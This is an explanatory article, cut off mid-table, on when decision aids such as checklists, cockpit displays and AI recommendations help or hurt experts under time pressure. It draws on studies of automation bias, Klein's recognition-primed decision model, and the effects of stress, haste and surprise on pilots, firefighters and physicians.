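# When Structured Decision Aids Help or Hurt Expert Judgment Under Time Pressure

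## What are decision aids, and what would it mean for one to help an expert?

A decision aid is anything outside the decider's head that structures a decision. Examples include checklists, scoring rules, cockpit displays, AI recommendations, and prompts that someone else wrote and the decider has memorized. Pilots, firefighters, emergency doctors and military commanders use such aids when they have minutes or seconds to act, and researchers in aviation and medicine have tested them for more than three decades, with mixed results. *Getting ON-TRAC, a team-centred design study of a reflexivity aid* (Mommers, Wulterkens and colleagues, 2025) surveys the medical literature and lists fewer omitted steps and closer adherence to guidelines among the benefits, and distraction, fixation on one problem and choice of the wrong aid among the harms.

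A pilot who suddenly loses cabin pressure at 30,000 feet has, on average, 30 seconds to a minute before lack of oxygen makes useful action impossible, according to *Aircraft Operations at Altitudes Above 25,000 Feet Mean Sea Level* (2015), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. The procedure is to put on an oxygen mask within five seconds, descend, preferably below 10,000 feet, and land as soon as possible. A checklist for this emergency is within arm's reach, but finding the page and reading it could take most of the available time. Pilots therefore learn putting on the mask as a memory item, a step they must perform from memory before opening the checklist.

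Lack of oxygen also impairs the judgment a pilot needs to decide whether there is time to read. The FAA guidance describes euphoria, a false sense of well-being, as probably the most dangerous symptom. Reading the checklist before putting on the mask can therefore be dangerous, but once the mask is on, the pilot has minutes to work with and the checklist helps with steps that people forget. Airlines disagree about how many steps pilots should do from memory. Burian (2014), in *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, compared eleven sets of airline checklists for NASA and found one with a single memory item and another with 87.

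### What aids do

Aids differ in how much of the work they take over, and in which part of it.

| What the aid does | Example | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Reminds | A checklist for an engine fire | Recognizing the emergency and picking the right list |
| Prompts reasoning | A mnemonic with the question "What else could it be?" | Finding the answer |
| Combines cues | A score that adds points for pulse, breathing and blood pressure | Taking the readings and acting on the total |
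| Describes | A cabin-pressure gauge | Working out what to do |
| Recommends | A cockpit display with the command "descend", or an AI system's suggested diagnosis | Accepting or rejecting the advice |
| Acts | An automatic landing system | Noticing a mistake and stopping it |

Engineers distinguish status displays, which show the state of a system and leave the user to decide what to do, from command displays, which show the action to take. AI advice is usually a form of command display, though an AI system that only highlights a suspicious area on a scan is closer to a status display.

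The rows are not ordered from weak aids to strong ones. A checklist spells out actions in more detail than most command displays do, but the user must first decide which checklist applies, and that decision is often the hard part.

You often can't tell what a decision aid does from its name. Medical writers use "cognitive aid" for alarms, apps, mnemonics and posters, and also for the crisis checklist, a list of steps that somebody reads during a specific emergency. Such a checklist differs from the guideline behind it in when it is used. *Human factors and airway management* describes cognitive aids as tools for use during the task, and the international algorithms, which are largely text, as mainly for education and training. The large team sheet that Mommers and colleagues developed for cardiac arrests holds the patient's history, a timeline of treatments and the list of possible causes,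 and it leaves the decisions to the team. It hangs on the wall like a checklist but functions mostly as a status display.

Mnemonics that prompt reasoning are the decision aids least directly connected to action. Chew, van Merriënboer and Durning (2016), in *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors*, built one for doctors who mean to check their own thinking but fail to when they are busy or after an interruption. They had a panel of experts judge which categories of error it covered. That is a reasonable first step in designing such a tool, but it does not test whether hurried doctors make fewer mistakes when they use the mnemonic.

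A small change in design can move an aid from one row of the table to another. Degani and Palmer's *Electronic checklists* (1991) compared a paper list with two electronic ones in a NASA flight simulator. One electronic version required the crew to acknowledge every completed item. The other sensed the state of the aircraft and ticked items off automatically, so it described the aircraft as well as reminding the crew. Mosier, Palmer and Degani's *Electronic Checklists* (1992) concluded from a simulated engine shutdown that lists of this kind discourage crews from gathering information, because crews read a system's state off the checklist when they should look at the system.

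### Help compared with what?

A decision aid helps an expert if that expert makes better judgments with it than without it. An aid's being more accurate than experts does not show that it helps them, because an AI system may read scans more accurately than doctors do and still make a particular doctor less accurate, if that doctor accepts its mistakes and rejects its correct readings.

Nobody can meet the same surprise twice, so experimenters usually approximate the comparison by randomly assigning similar people to work with or without the aid. Offering an aid can also have a different effect from using it. In the *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids*, with 80 teams of doctors, cognitive aids reduced the risk of missing essential steps by 9 percentage points overall, and by 17 percentage points in an analysis restricted to teams that followed the protocol.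 A hospital that buys checklists should expect a reduction closer to the smaller figure. The larger figure may also overstate the aid's benefit, since teams that use a checklist could differ in other ways from teams that ignore it.

The comparison also needs an outcome. Four are in use:

- **Steps omitted.** Observers can count these reliably, but the count treats every step as equally important and assumes that the list is right.
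- **Time taken.** This may mean time to the first action or time to the one that matters most.
- **Quality of the decision.** Somebody has to know what the right decision was, which is easy in a scripted scenario and often contentious after a real event.
- **Harm avoided.** This is the outcome that patients and passengers care about, and studies measure it least.

A decision aid can improve an expert's performance on one measure and worsen it on another. Suppose a patient on the operating table has a severe allergic reaction, and the full response has twelve steps, of which an injection of adrenaline is the most urgent. Working from memory, the anaesthetist injects after 50 seconds and forgets four of the other steps. With a checklist, the same anaesthetist forgets only one step but injects after 80 seconds, because a colleague has to find the page and read it aloud. The checklist reduced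 omissions but delayed the most urgent step. Whether the patient is better off depends on whether a 30-second delay does more harm than forgetting three more steps, which can't be determined from either measure. A designer who saw this result might print the adrenaline step at the top in large type, or have anaesthetists memorise it and use the checklist for the rest.

The same problem arises in real studies. Mommers and colleagues found that large information screens helped resuscitation teams follow protocol more closely in simulations, but some of the same studies reported that teams became fixated on or distracted by the screen and so lost awareness of the wider situation.

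### Expertise, seniority, haste and stress

An expert is someone whose performance in a domain comes from long practice in it. Experts often decide by recognition, taking the first workable action that a familiar situation suggests. Years of service are weak evidence of this kind of practice, particularly for emergencies. A captain with decades of airline flying may never have lost cabin pressure outside a simulator. *A Digital Cognitive Aid for Anesthesia to Support Intraoperative Crisis Management* points out that people are bad at retrieving information they rarely use, and a rare emergency requires such information. A senior doctor can therefore be an expert at routine operations but close to a beginner when a rare crisis occurs during one.

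Many studies nonetheless sort people by experience, because it is easy to record. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least and the most experienced radiologists did almost equally well, at 79.7 and 82.3 percent correct. When it was wrong, they fell to 19.8 and 45.5 percent. These figures compare good advice with bad. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, they do not show whether the radiologists did better with the aid than they would have done alone.

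Time pressure means having less time than the decider needs to work through the problem fully. Burian instead defines it as the strain a person feels when time runs short. The two usually occur together, so researchers often treat them as one, but either can occur without the other. The pilot at 30,000 feet, in the early stages of oxygen starvation, has almost no time and may feel wonderful. A crew with a damaged aircraft and plenty of fuel may be frightened but have an hour to think. The distinction matters for design because a long checklist can help the frightened crew, by making up for what fear does to memory, but would be useless to a calm pilot with twenty seconds.

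### Automation bias and override

When an aid describes, recommends or acts, its users may rely on its output instead of checking for themselves. This reliance on a machine is called automation bias. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task on a desktop computer, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the gauges were always right but that the monitor was sometimes wrong. Of the 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

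The students with the monitor did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the monitor failed to flag, while the unaided students missed 0.18. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the monitor's six wrong instructions, although the gauges contradicted them. The students guessed that the monitor caught about 81 percent of events when it actually caught 94, so excessive trust, at least of the kind people report, does not explain why they failed to check the gauges.

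By a rough calculation from Skitka's totals, the monitor led students to give about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. It therefore helped overall if all errors are equally bad, but hurt if an error on one of those 12 events does more than about 1.8 times the harm of an error on one of the other 88. If the monitor had been wrong on a fifth of all events and the students had relied on it to the same degree, its advantage would have vanished even with all errors counted equally.

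These were students, but the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in experts as well as beginners. Complacency here means paying less attention to a machine because it usually works. It occurred mostly when other tasks competed for people's attention, as they often do in urgent work, and simple practice did not remove it. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, describes automation bias as strongest under time pressure and after a run of accurate output. It attributes omission errors to doctors taking the absence of an alert, or a low risk score, as reassurance.

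The usual safeguard is override, in which a person rejects, stops or reverses what a machine advises or does. The word also covers a machine doing the same to a person. Both possibilities arose in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. The pilots put on their masks at once. AINonline's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that the emergency system then engaged by itself, chose an airport, flew there and landed. The pilots were conscious throughout and could have taken back control. Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the operator called their choice to leave the system in control "conservative judgment", and that during the flight the system automatically broadcast radio messages that the pilots were incapacitated.

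Everyone landed safely, but a safe landing alone doesn't show whether the aid helped. That requires comparing the flight with what the same crew might have done unaided. A reader commenting under Ryan's article made that comparison and didn't see the flight as a success for the aid. In this one person's reconstruction, a crew flying by hand could have turned west over falling ground and descended almost at once, whereas the system held 18,000 feet across a mountain range for ten minutes.

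### Why most of the evidence comes from simulators

Serious emergencies are rare and unpredictable, and causing one for research would be indefensible. The FAA guidance forbids depressurizing an aircraft even for training, so pilots rehearse by putting on masks and flying the descent. In a simulator, an experimenter can present the same engine failure to every crew, assign the aid at random, record each omitted step, and plant a wrong recommendation to see who follows it. These experiments provide better evidence of whether and how an aid changes behaviour than any collection of accident reports.

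These experiments have several weaknesses. Samples are often small; Degani and Palmer had twelve crews. Participants expect something to go wrong and have often just practised with the aid, so they are more likely to remember that it exists than a team working at four in the morning. Expecting trouble should also improve performance without the aid, so the difference between the aided and unaided groups is more trustworthy than either group's level of performance. A harder problem is that experimenters must plant enough errors in the aid's advice to measure their effect. The mammogram study had 12 in its last 40 cases. A deployed system that failed so often would soon lose its users' trust. One that fails once in a thousand cases does less damage in total, but its users may have stopped checking its advice by the time it fails. Experiments could therefore overstate the total harm of bad advice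 and understate the chance that a person follows any single piece of it.

Simulations can't measure how much harm a decision aid prevents, because they use mannequins instead of patients. Hospitals can measure this, but only slowly. After an aid had been in real use for a year, Mommers and colleagues surveyed 84 members of resuscitation teams, who rated its effect on team performance at 3.8 out of 5. These ratings are opinions, and the aid's effect on patients remains to be studied. The hospital admits about 125 people a year whose hearts stopped before they arrived. To detect a rise in survival from, say, 20 to 25 percent by the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 1,100 patients in each group. At that rate, this hospital would need more than 17 years to enroll them.

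## How do experienced people decide when there is little time?

To say whether an aid improves an expert's decisions, researchers need to know how the expert decides without one. Until the 1980s they had little evidence about this, because most experiments gave students an unfamiliar problem, a fixed set of options and enough time to compare them. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) describes how the US Army Research Institute started a programme in 1985 to make decision research more useful in the field. That year the institute also hired Klein Associates, Gary Klein's psychology firm, to study decisions made under extreme time pressure.

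Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, recalls choosing city firefighters because their commanders seemed to have become expert at decisions under time pressure. But according to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from Klein's training company, ShadowBox Training, the first fire chief predicted a short interview because he never made decisions and just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that it wasn't written down.

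Other researchers were finding similar things among doctors, pilots and plant operators. In 1989 the institute brought more than 30 of them to a workshop in Dayton, Ohio, which led to the 1993 book. They study how experienced people decide in real settings with high stakes, uncertainty and little time, an approach called naturalistic decision making. In one chapter of the book, Raanan Lipshitz compares nine models from this work. In all nine, working out what is going on is at least as important as weighing up what to do.

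### What the fire commanders described

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. The officers described 32 difficult incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak.

The group later named its interview technique the critical decision method. The officer first tells the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then draw a timeline and go through the incident again. At each decision point they ask what the officer could see, what the aim was, what else was possible, and how someone less experienced might have gone wrong. They avoid simply asking "why?" because that invites people to make up reasons afterwards. An interview took about two hours, and coding one incident took three to seven hours.

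A decision point was any moment when another course of action was open, whether or not the officer had thought of it. If an officer could not name an alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish beginner might have done, and sometimes they suggested an alternative themselves. They identified 156 decision points. At 127 of these (81 percent), the officer recognized the situation and knew what to do. At 11, the situation was unfamiliar and the officer had to invent a response. Officers compared options at only 18, so 88 percent of the decisions involved no comparison. (Elsewhere the report gives the number of comparisons as 16.) Officers estimated that they made 78 percent of the decisions in under a minute, not counting the time they spent sizing up the situation.

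One fire was very different from the others. An oil tank ruptured and ignited at a rural pumping station in midwinter, and the local fire chiefs had never seen anything like it. It burned for a week, and they made little progress until they brought in consultants who had fought such fires before. Officers compared options at 8 of the 22 decision points in this fire and at 10 of the 134 in the other incidents. ShadowBox Training attributes most of the exceptions to this fire and leaves it out, which raises the share of decisions made by recognition to 117 of 134. By the original count, however, 17 of the 29 exceptions came from the other incidents.

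The share of decisions made without comparison also depends on the definition of a decision point. If a commander does something obvious that a beginner might not have done, it counts as one of these decisions, so including many such moments raises the share. The group's later studies, which Klein and colleagues list in the 1993 book, produced lower figures.

| Who decided | Decision points | Share handled by recognition |
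|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders, including trivial decisions | 156 | 80% |
| Experienced city fire commanders, non-routine decisions only | 48 | 58% |
| Newer city fire commanders, non-routine decisions only | 33 | 46% |
| Wildland fire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in their first ten days of training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers under no time pressure | 51 | 60% |

The table supports the claim that experienced people use recognition for somewhat more than half of their difficult decisions, and beginners for somewhat less than half. This is weaker than Klein's conclusion from the same figures that recognition is the most common strategy even for difficult decisions. The engineers had time to compare options but still used recognition 60 percent of the time, which suggests that time pressure is not what makes people rely on it.

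Even where the figures are lower, the remaining decisions may not have been comparisons of options. *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) reports that in the study of experienced and newer city commanders, the commanders openly compared options at under 12.5 percent of decision points. When they deliberated, they mostly considered what was happening. In the wildland study itself, comparison was more common for organizational decisions, such as whether to relieve somebody of command. Recognition accounted for 39 percent of organizational decisions and 56 percent of decisions about fighting the fire.

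### The recognition-primed decision model

The group built its model of the recognition-primed decision from the first set of interviews. In this model, an expert recognizes a situation as familiar, picks the first workable action that comes to mind, and checks it by imagining it carried out. An expert who recognizes the situation also knows which cues to watch, which goals are realistic, what to expect next, and what action is typical.

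Fire officers seldom traced their decisions to one remembered fire. After hundreds of house fires, they had a general sense of how such fires develop, and they used memories of particular fires mainly as warnings. One commander noticed a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back.

A fire in December 1981 shows how cues, goals, expectations and typical actions fit together. A captain responded to a report of a fire in the basement of a four-storey apartment building and saw no smoke or flames from the front. In the basement he found flames climbing the laundry chute, and he recognized a fire that was spreading up a vertical shaft and had probably just started. The cue to watch was how far up the chute it had gone. His goal was to put the fire out, he expected his crew to be able to get above it, and the typical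 action was to send a hose to an upper floor.

The model has three variants, which differ in what happens between recognition and action:

- **Simple match.** The captain orders the hose upstairs at once. As far as his account shows, this is what he did.
- **Evaluation.** He first imagines the crew climbing the stairs, connecting the hose and spraying water down the chute. If nothing goes wrong in his imagination, he gives the order.
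- **Repair or rejection.** He imagines the same thing but sees that the flames will have passed the second floor before the water arrives. He repairs the plan by sending the hose to the third floor, or rejects it and considers the next most typical action, which might be evacuating the building.

The next events show why expectations matter. The crews reported that the fire had already passed the first floor, then the second, then the third. The captain walked back to the front and saw flames rolling along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing. He recognized a different kind of fire, which was spreading through the building and threatening everyone in it. His goal became rescue, and the front stairs, which had hardly mattered before, became the escape route. He called for reinforcements, and about twenty people got out. He never listed the options and chose between them. In the 1995 talk,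 Klein treats this kind of rethinking as a separate level, between matching a situation and evaluating an action.

An expert can notice that a situation doesn't match expectations before knowing why. Another officer was spraying water on flames at the back of a house when he noticed that it was having little effect and that the room was oddly hot and quiet. He ordered his crew out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues suggest he was responding to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which usually go together.

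In the clearest real case of rejecting options, a semi-conscious woman was lying face down across the metal supports of a highway sign, and a lieutenant had to secure her before she fell. He imagined fitting the standard harness and saw that it would require turning her over, which would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, and then a different way of using the strap because it was too complicated to explain. Finally he chose a ladder belt, which his crew could fasten from behind. He decided in less than a minute. But firefighters wear ladder belts over thick coats, so the belt was too big for the woman, and she slid out of it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below.

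### The classical alternative

Klein contrasts this with the rational choice model, in which the decider lists the options, chooses criteria for judging them, gives each criterion a weight, rates every option on every criterion and picks the option with the highest total. For an option *a* judged on *n* criteria, the total is

V(*a*) = w₁r₁(*a*) + w₂r₂(*a*) + … + wₙrₙ(*a*),

where each *w* is a weight and each *r* a rating. Four options and five criteria require 20 ratings. At three seconds each, these would take a full minute, which is longer than the fire commanders spent on most decisions. The decider also has no answer until the sums are finished, whereas someone who is checking one action at a time can carry it out whenever waiting becomes too dangerous.

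People using the rational choice model look for the best option, while those using the recognition-primed model stop at the first one that will do, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Satisficing makes sense when a fire is growing quickly, because a good action now may do more than a better one in three minutes. It makes less sense when someone needs to find the best or worst possibility. Klein and colleagues give the example of predicting an enemy's next move, where settling on the first plausible answer can lead to tunnel vision. They also expect people to compare options when the data are abstract, when interested parties disagree, or when somebody will have to justify the choice.

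### Tests of the model

A central assumption of the model is that the first action an expert thinks of will be good. Klein and three colleagues tested this with chess players in 1995 and found that the first moves the players thought of were much better than chance. Johnson and Raab reported a similar result in 2003. These results support the assumption, but chance is a low standard in chess, where many legal moves are terrible. Chess players can also see the whole board, while the captain in the basement could not see the fourth floor.

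Tissington (2004) tested the model on British fire officers over five years and concluded that its basic idea held. But he found that officers thought about crew safety, people in need of rescue, time pressure and how well the fire was contained, and he points out that these are not the four things the model predicts. The two lists may not conflict as much as he suggests. Rescue can be a goal, and the spread of a fire can be an expectation, so Tissington may have found what officers think about, while Klein described the form those thoughts take. In that case, though, the model's four categories are so broad that almost any thought would fit one of them, so finding these categories in an interview is weak evidence for the model.

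The best evidence on what commanders do comes from helmet-camera video. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) analysed recordings by UK incident commanders and used the footage to prompt the commanders' memories. *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue* (Cohen-Hatton and Honey) summarizes the results. The recordings covered 33 incidents, including some that posed little threat to life and some major road accidents. Coders labelled each stretch of activity as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out. After assessing the situation, commanders were significantly more likely to act than to plan, even at the start of an incident, when one would most expect planning. Official British guidance instead tells commanders to gather information, consider alternatives and make a plan before acting.

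### Can the commanders' accounts be trusted?

People often explain their own behaviour badly, and faulty memory makes their accounts less reliable. Thirteen of the 32 incidents in the original study had happened more than a year before the interview. The researchers did not formally check whether different coders would classify the decisions the same way. Coders in a later study agreed 87 to 94 percent of the time, but their agreement does not show that the officers' accounts were accurate.

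There is good reason to doubt that officers simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear. The researchers had expected commanders to compare two options at a time, and thought even this was a radical idea. In the interviews, they looked for deliberation first and turned to other explanations only when they found none. Officers kept denying that they had compared anything, even when the interviewers suggested alternatives. The helmet-camera study later found a similar pattern without relying on memory alone.

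However, video cannot show what a commander is thinking. Cohen-Hatton and Honey accept that commanders may plan silently, and commanders did plan aloud more often after brief training. In the 1993 book, Klein argues that nobody can prove that something isn't happening, so people who believe in hidden comparisons must prove that they occur. This isn't a strong argument, because his own claim is also about what goes on in people's heads, and the interviews show only that officers did not notice themselves comparing options. His argument about time is better. A full comparison in under a minute seems unlikely, although a quick unconscious preference for one action over another remains possible. The distinction may matter little for the design of aids, because a form with boxes to fill in would not resemble a fast, unconscious comparison either.

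### Do experts decide well this way?

Klein and colleagues say they were interested in how the officers decided, not in whether the decisions were right, so the fireground study cannot show how good those decisions were. They did find errors of judgment in some of the incidents.

One way recognition can fail in this model is that an expert recognizes the wrong situation. In 2013, firefighters in West, Texas, attacked a fire at a fertilizer depot much as they would have attacked any burning building. They did not know how quickly the ammonium nitrate stored there could explode, and several died in the explosion. *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* (Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show why responders rely on familiar patterns, and warns that unfamiliar hazards and misleading cues make this risky. New hazards such as lithium-ion batteries could make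 the problem more common.

Imagination can also fail. One of Klein's examples of the model is an Israeli general deciding what to do about a Libyan airliner that had flown off course. The general tried to imagine why an honest pilot would pretend to land and then flee west. He could not think of a reason, concluded that the flight was not innocent, and ordered his forces to bring it down. It was an ordinary passenger flight that had lost its way. Klein writes that even in hindsight it is hard to name a better strategy, but an obvious improvement is to treat failing to imagine an innocent explanation as only weak evidence that none exists, especially when the person imagining has no experience of flying a lost airliner.

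In defence of recognition, Klein reviewed 25 poor decisions and found that lack of experience was by far the most common cause, followed by lack of timely information. In the remaining cases the decider had all the information but explained away each warning sign, which shows that having the right information is not always enough. The review suggests that recognition usually fails because people lack experience, and that the remedy is more practice. But it cannot show how often experienced people decide badly, because it leaves out all the good decisions.

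ShadowBox Training adds that laboratory studies make intuition look worse than it is because they test people who have no relevant experience. That is a fair criticism of experiments on students, but whether a particular expert's intuition is sound still depends on the work offering reliable cues and enough feedback to learn them, as Kahneman and Klein later agreed.

### What the model predicts about aids

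If experts decide by recognition, an aid that makes them list and compare options will replace a fast method they are good at with a slow one they seldom use. Klein and colleagues hypothesize that people under time pressure will ignore aids that offer options, or will perform worse with them, while aids that help them understand the situation will improve performance. This hypothesis favours status displays over aids that require a comparison. Their study did not test any aids, but they cited two earlier experiments in which training in analytic methods helped people who had enough time but showed no benefit when time was short.

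Later evidence is consistent with the prediction but doesn't establish it. Kern and colleagues report that emergency services still make little use of digital decision support at the scene of an incident, partly because designers of these tools assume that commanders analyse alternatives. But people can leave an aid unused for many other reasons, including cost and poor design. It is also not enough for an aid to describe the situation. Kern and colleagues warn that systems which show large amounts of raw data may add to a commander's workload without making the situation clearer.

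The prediction should also depend on who uses the aid. Beginners, and experts facing something new, lose less by comparing options because their first ideas aren't reliable. The fire chiefs at the pumping station had days to think and no relevant experience, so a structured comparison might have helped them.

In this model, the harm comes from having to compare a suggested option with others. The model gives no reason to think that the suggestion is harmful in itself. The lieutenant on the overpass considered four ways of securing the woman but never thought of tying a rope around her wrists, which the researchers judged the only method that would have worked. Firefighters no longer thought of rope as rescue equipment. If a colleague had said "rope" or a screen had displayed the word, he would have had one more action to imagine, and he could have checked it in seconds.

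## What do stress, haste and surprise do to expert performance?

To decide by recognition, an expert has to notice the right cues, remember what usually goes with them and have a roughly accurate picture of what is happening. An emergency can interfere with all of this by frightening the expert, leaving too little time to think, or taking the expert by surprise. Each of these does a different kind of damage, and experimenters have had some success studying them separately.

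### Stress

Stress competes with the task for working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once. A pilot working out whether the aircraft can glide to a runway has to keep track of height, distance and wind, and fear makes that harder. Stress also narrows attention. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, explain that a threat draws mental effort away from a person's own goals and towards whatever is causing alarm. For example, a pilot may concentrate on a warning sound and stop checking the airspeed.

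Stress may also make people less likely to reason a problem through and more likely to do what comes easily, though the evidence for this is thinner. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* takes the idea from a theoretical model whose creators wrote only that stress "is thought to cause" this shift. The shift might make little difference to a fire captain who already decides by recognition. It would do more harm when the easy response is wrong, as when a pilot applies an explanation that fitted a recent problem but only partly fits the current one.

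To measure how much mental capacity a fright takes up, Chen and colleagues had 26 professional pilots fly a simulated light aircraft while listening to digits. The pilots pressed a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. During some of the flights, an engine failed, cargo crashed towards the tail or lightning struck. Afterwards the pilots rated how startled they had been on a five-point scale that covered a pounding heart, fear and stress. Each extra point was associated with responses about 49 milliseconds slower, but not with more mistakes.

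In one study, pilots took about a quarter of a second longer to respond when an engine failed than on a normal take-off, even after the researchers adjusted for how startled and surprised they were. This was probably because they were busy keeping the aircraft under control. A lightning strike startled them most on average, but it required no action, and their responses soon returned to normal. Real danger may well have a larger effect, since these pilots knew they couldn't be hurt. Still, some of what looks like the effect of fear in an emergency may come from having too much to do.

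Stress also tends to coincide with rarely practised procedures and ambiguous instrument readings, as Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015) point out in *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a review for NASA.

### Haste

Chess is useful for studying haste because experimenters can shorten the time available without frightening the players, and strong players can grade every move. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) showed four positions to 92 players from the German Chess Association's mailing list. For each position, the players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to add other candidates, and then four minutes to work through the consequences and choose the best move.

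The players' moves earned an average expert rating of 2.32 under time pressure and 2.93 without it. Most of the gain came in tactical positions, where a player has to find a concrete threat or defence immediately. The average rose from 2.22 to 3.11 in these positions and from 2.41 to 2.75 in strategic positions, which leave more freedom for long-term planning. Raab and colleagues conclude that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. However, the benefit of extra time may be smaller than the averages suggest, because the players took part online and had far more opportunity to consult a chess program in four minutes than in 15 seconds.

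Time pressure may not harm the best players' moves. Raab and colleagues were repeating an experiment from *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), by Medvegy and colleagues. In that experiment, time pressure worsened the moves of weaker players but not those of the top group, who were rated above 2,399. However, the study had only 34 players, split into three groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate decline among the masters.

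The two studies also disagree about first ideas, which matter a great deal in the recognition-primed model. Medvegy's players tended to think of their best move first, and quality fell with each further move they suggested. In the German sample, which was larger and had weaker players, the first move was not significantly better than the second, third or fourth, and players kept it as their final choice only 37 percent of the time. So an expert's first idea may deserve special trust only at a skill level that many experienced people never reach.

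Experiments on doctors give mixed results. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, a review, describes one in which 42 physicians diagnosed written cases. The half who were made to feel that they were falling behind worked significantly faster and made significantly less accurate diagnoses. *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure* (ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues, 2018) describes a later experiment in which hurried physicians reported more stress (5.80 against 4.69) and thought of fewer plausible diagnoses (0.37 against 0.51).

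ALQahtani and colleagues conclude that time pressure causes errors by raising stress and by reducing the number of diagnoses a physician considers. They report significant links from time pressure to both stress and the number of diagnoses, but no significant link from either of these to accuracy, so the study does not establish why the hurried physicians made mistakes. It does show that it is hard to hurry people without also stressing them.

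Other researchers found that time pressure did not reduce accuracy. Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, cite two experiments, by Norman and colleagues and by Monteiro and colleagues, in which doctors who worked as fast as possible were as accurate as those who worked as thoroughly as possible. In their own experiment, 39 emergency physicians read about a patient with a blood clot in the lung and listed the three most likely diagnoses. Some had 62 seconds to read the case, and the others had no limit. The limit had no significant effect on whether they listed the clot (*p* = 0.09), though a study this small can't rule out a substantial effect.

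One version of the case opened with textbook terms such as "hemoptysis", while the other scattered the same facts through the text in plainer words, such as "blood-tinged sputum". Among the 32 physicians who listed the clot, those who read the textbook version were more likely to rank it first, and so were those with a time limit. The estimate for the time limit is extremely imprecise, with an odds ratio between 1.4 and 121. If the effect is real, haste made these physicians commit more firmly to one diagnosis. That helped here because the diagnosis was right, but it could be dangerous when the first description of a patient points to the wrong disease.

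Correct decisions are often quick. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, timed 117 trainee doctors on eight cases each. The trainees averaged 115 seconds on correct diagnoses and 129 on incorrect ones. The difference held within individuals, so it can't be explained simply by better doctors being faster. It probably arose because each trainee found some cases easy and solved them quickly. Nobody was hurrying the trainees, so the result doesn't show that a time limit would have been harmless.

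These findings are compatible if a time limit does harm only when it cuts off thinking that would have changed the answer. A doctor who recognizes pneumonia within 20 seconds loses nothing by stopping, and one who has never heard of the patient's disease would gain little from another two minutes. A time limit should do the most harm when the doctor has the knowledge but needs time to put it together. The tactical chess positions fit this description, because the players knew the rules and patterns but had to calculate several moves ahead.

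### Surprise

Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. Startle is a rapid physical and emotional reaction to something sudden and threatening, and includes blinking, flinching and a racing heart. Either can occur without much of the other. The pilots in Chen and colleagues' simulator were surprised but not very startled when the main display went black.

In 2013 Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 responded correctly when emergencies matched those they had practised in training. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. They evidently knew the correct responses but couldn't always tell which emergency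 they were in, a problem that tests using only the standard versions would have missed.

The unfamiliar versions may simply have been harder. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* by giving 20 airline pilots the same emergency twice, once with a warning and once without. The emergency was a stall, in which a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. To recover, a pilot has to push the nose down, even if the aircraft is already losing height.

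All the pilots first reviewed the recovery procedure and practised on eight different emergencies. In the expected version, the experimenters told them that a stall would occur as they crossed a landmark. In the surprise version, the experimenters pretended that the stall practice was over and that a new session, on illusions of movement, had begun. They asked each pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle, and while the pilot was looking at it, a sudden tailwind caused the stall. Half the pilots did the surprise version first, so practice on one version can't explain the difference.

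| Recovery step | Pilots who met the standard when expecting the stall | Pilots who met it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down firmly and long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

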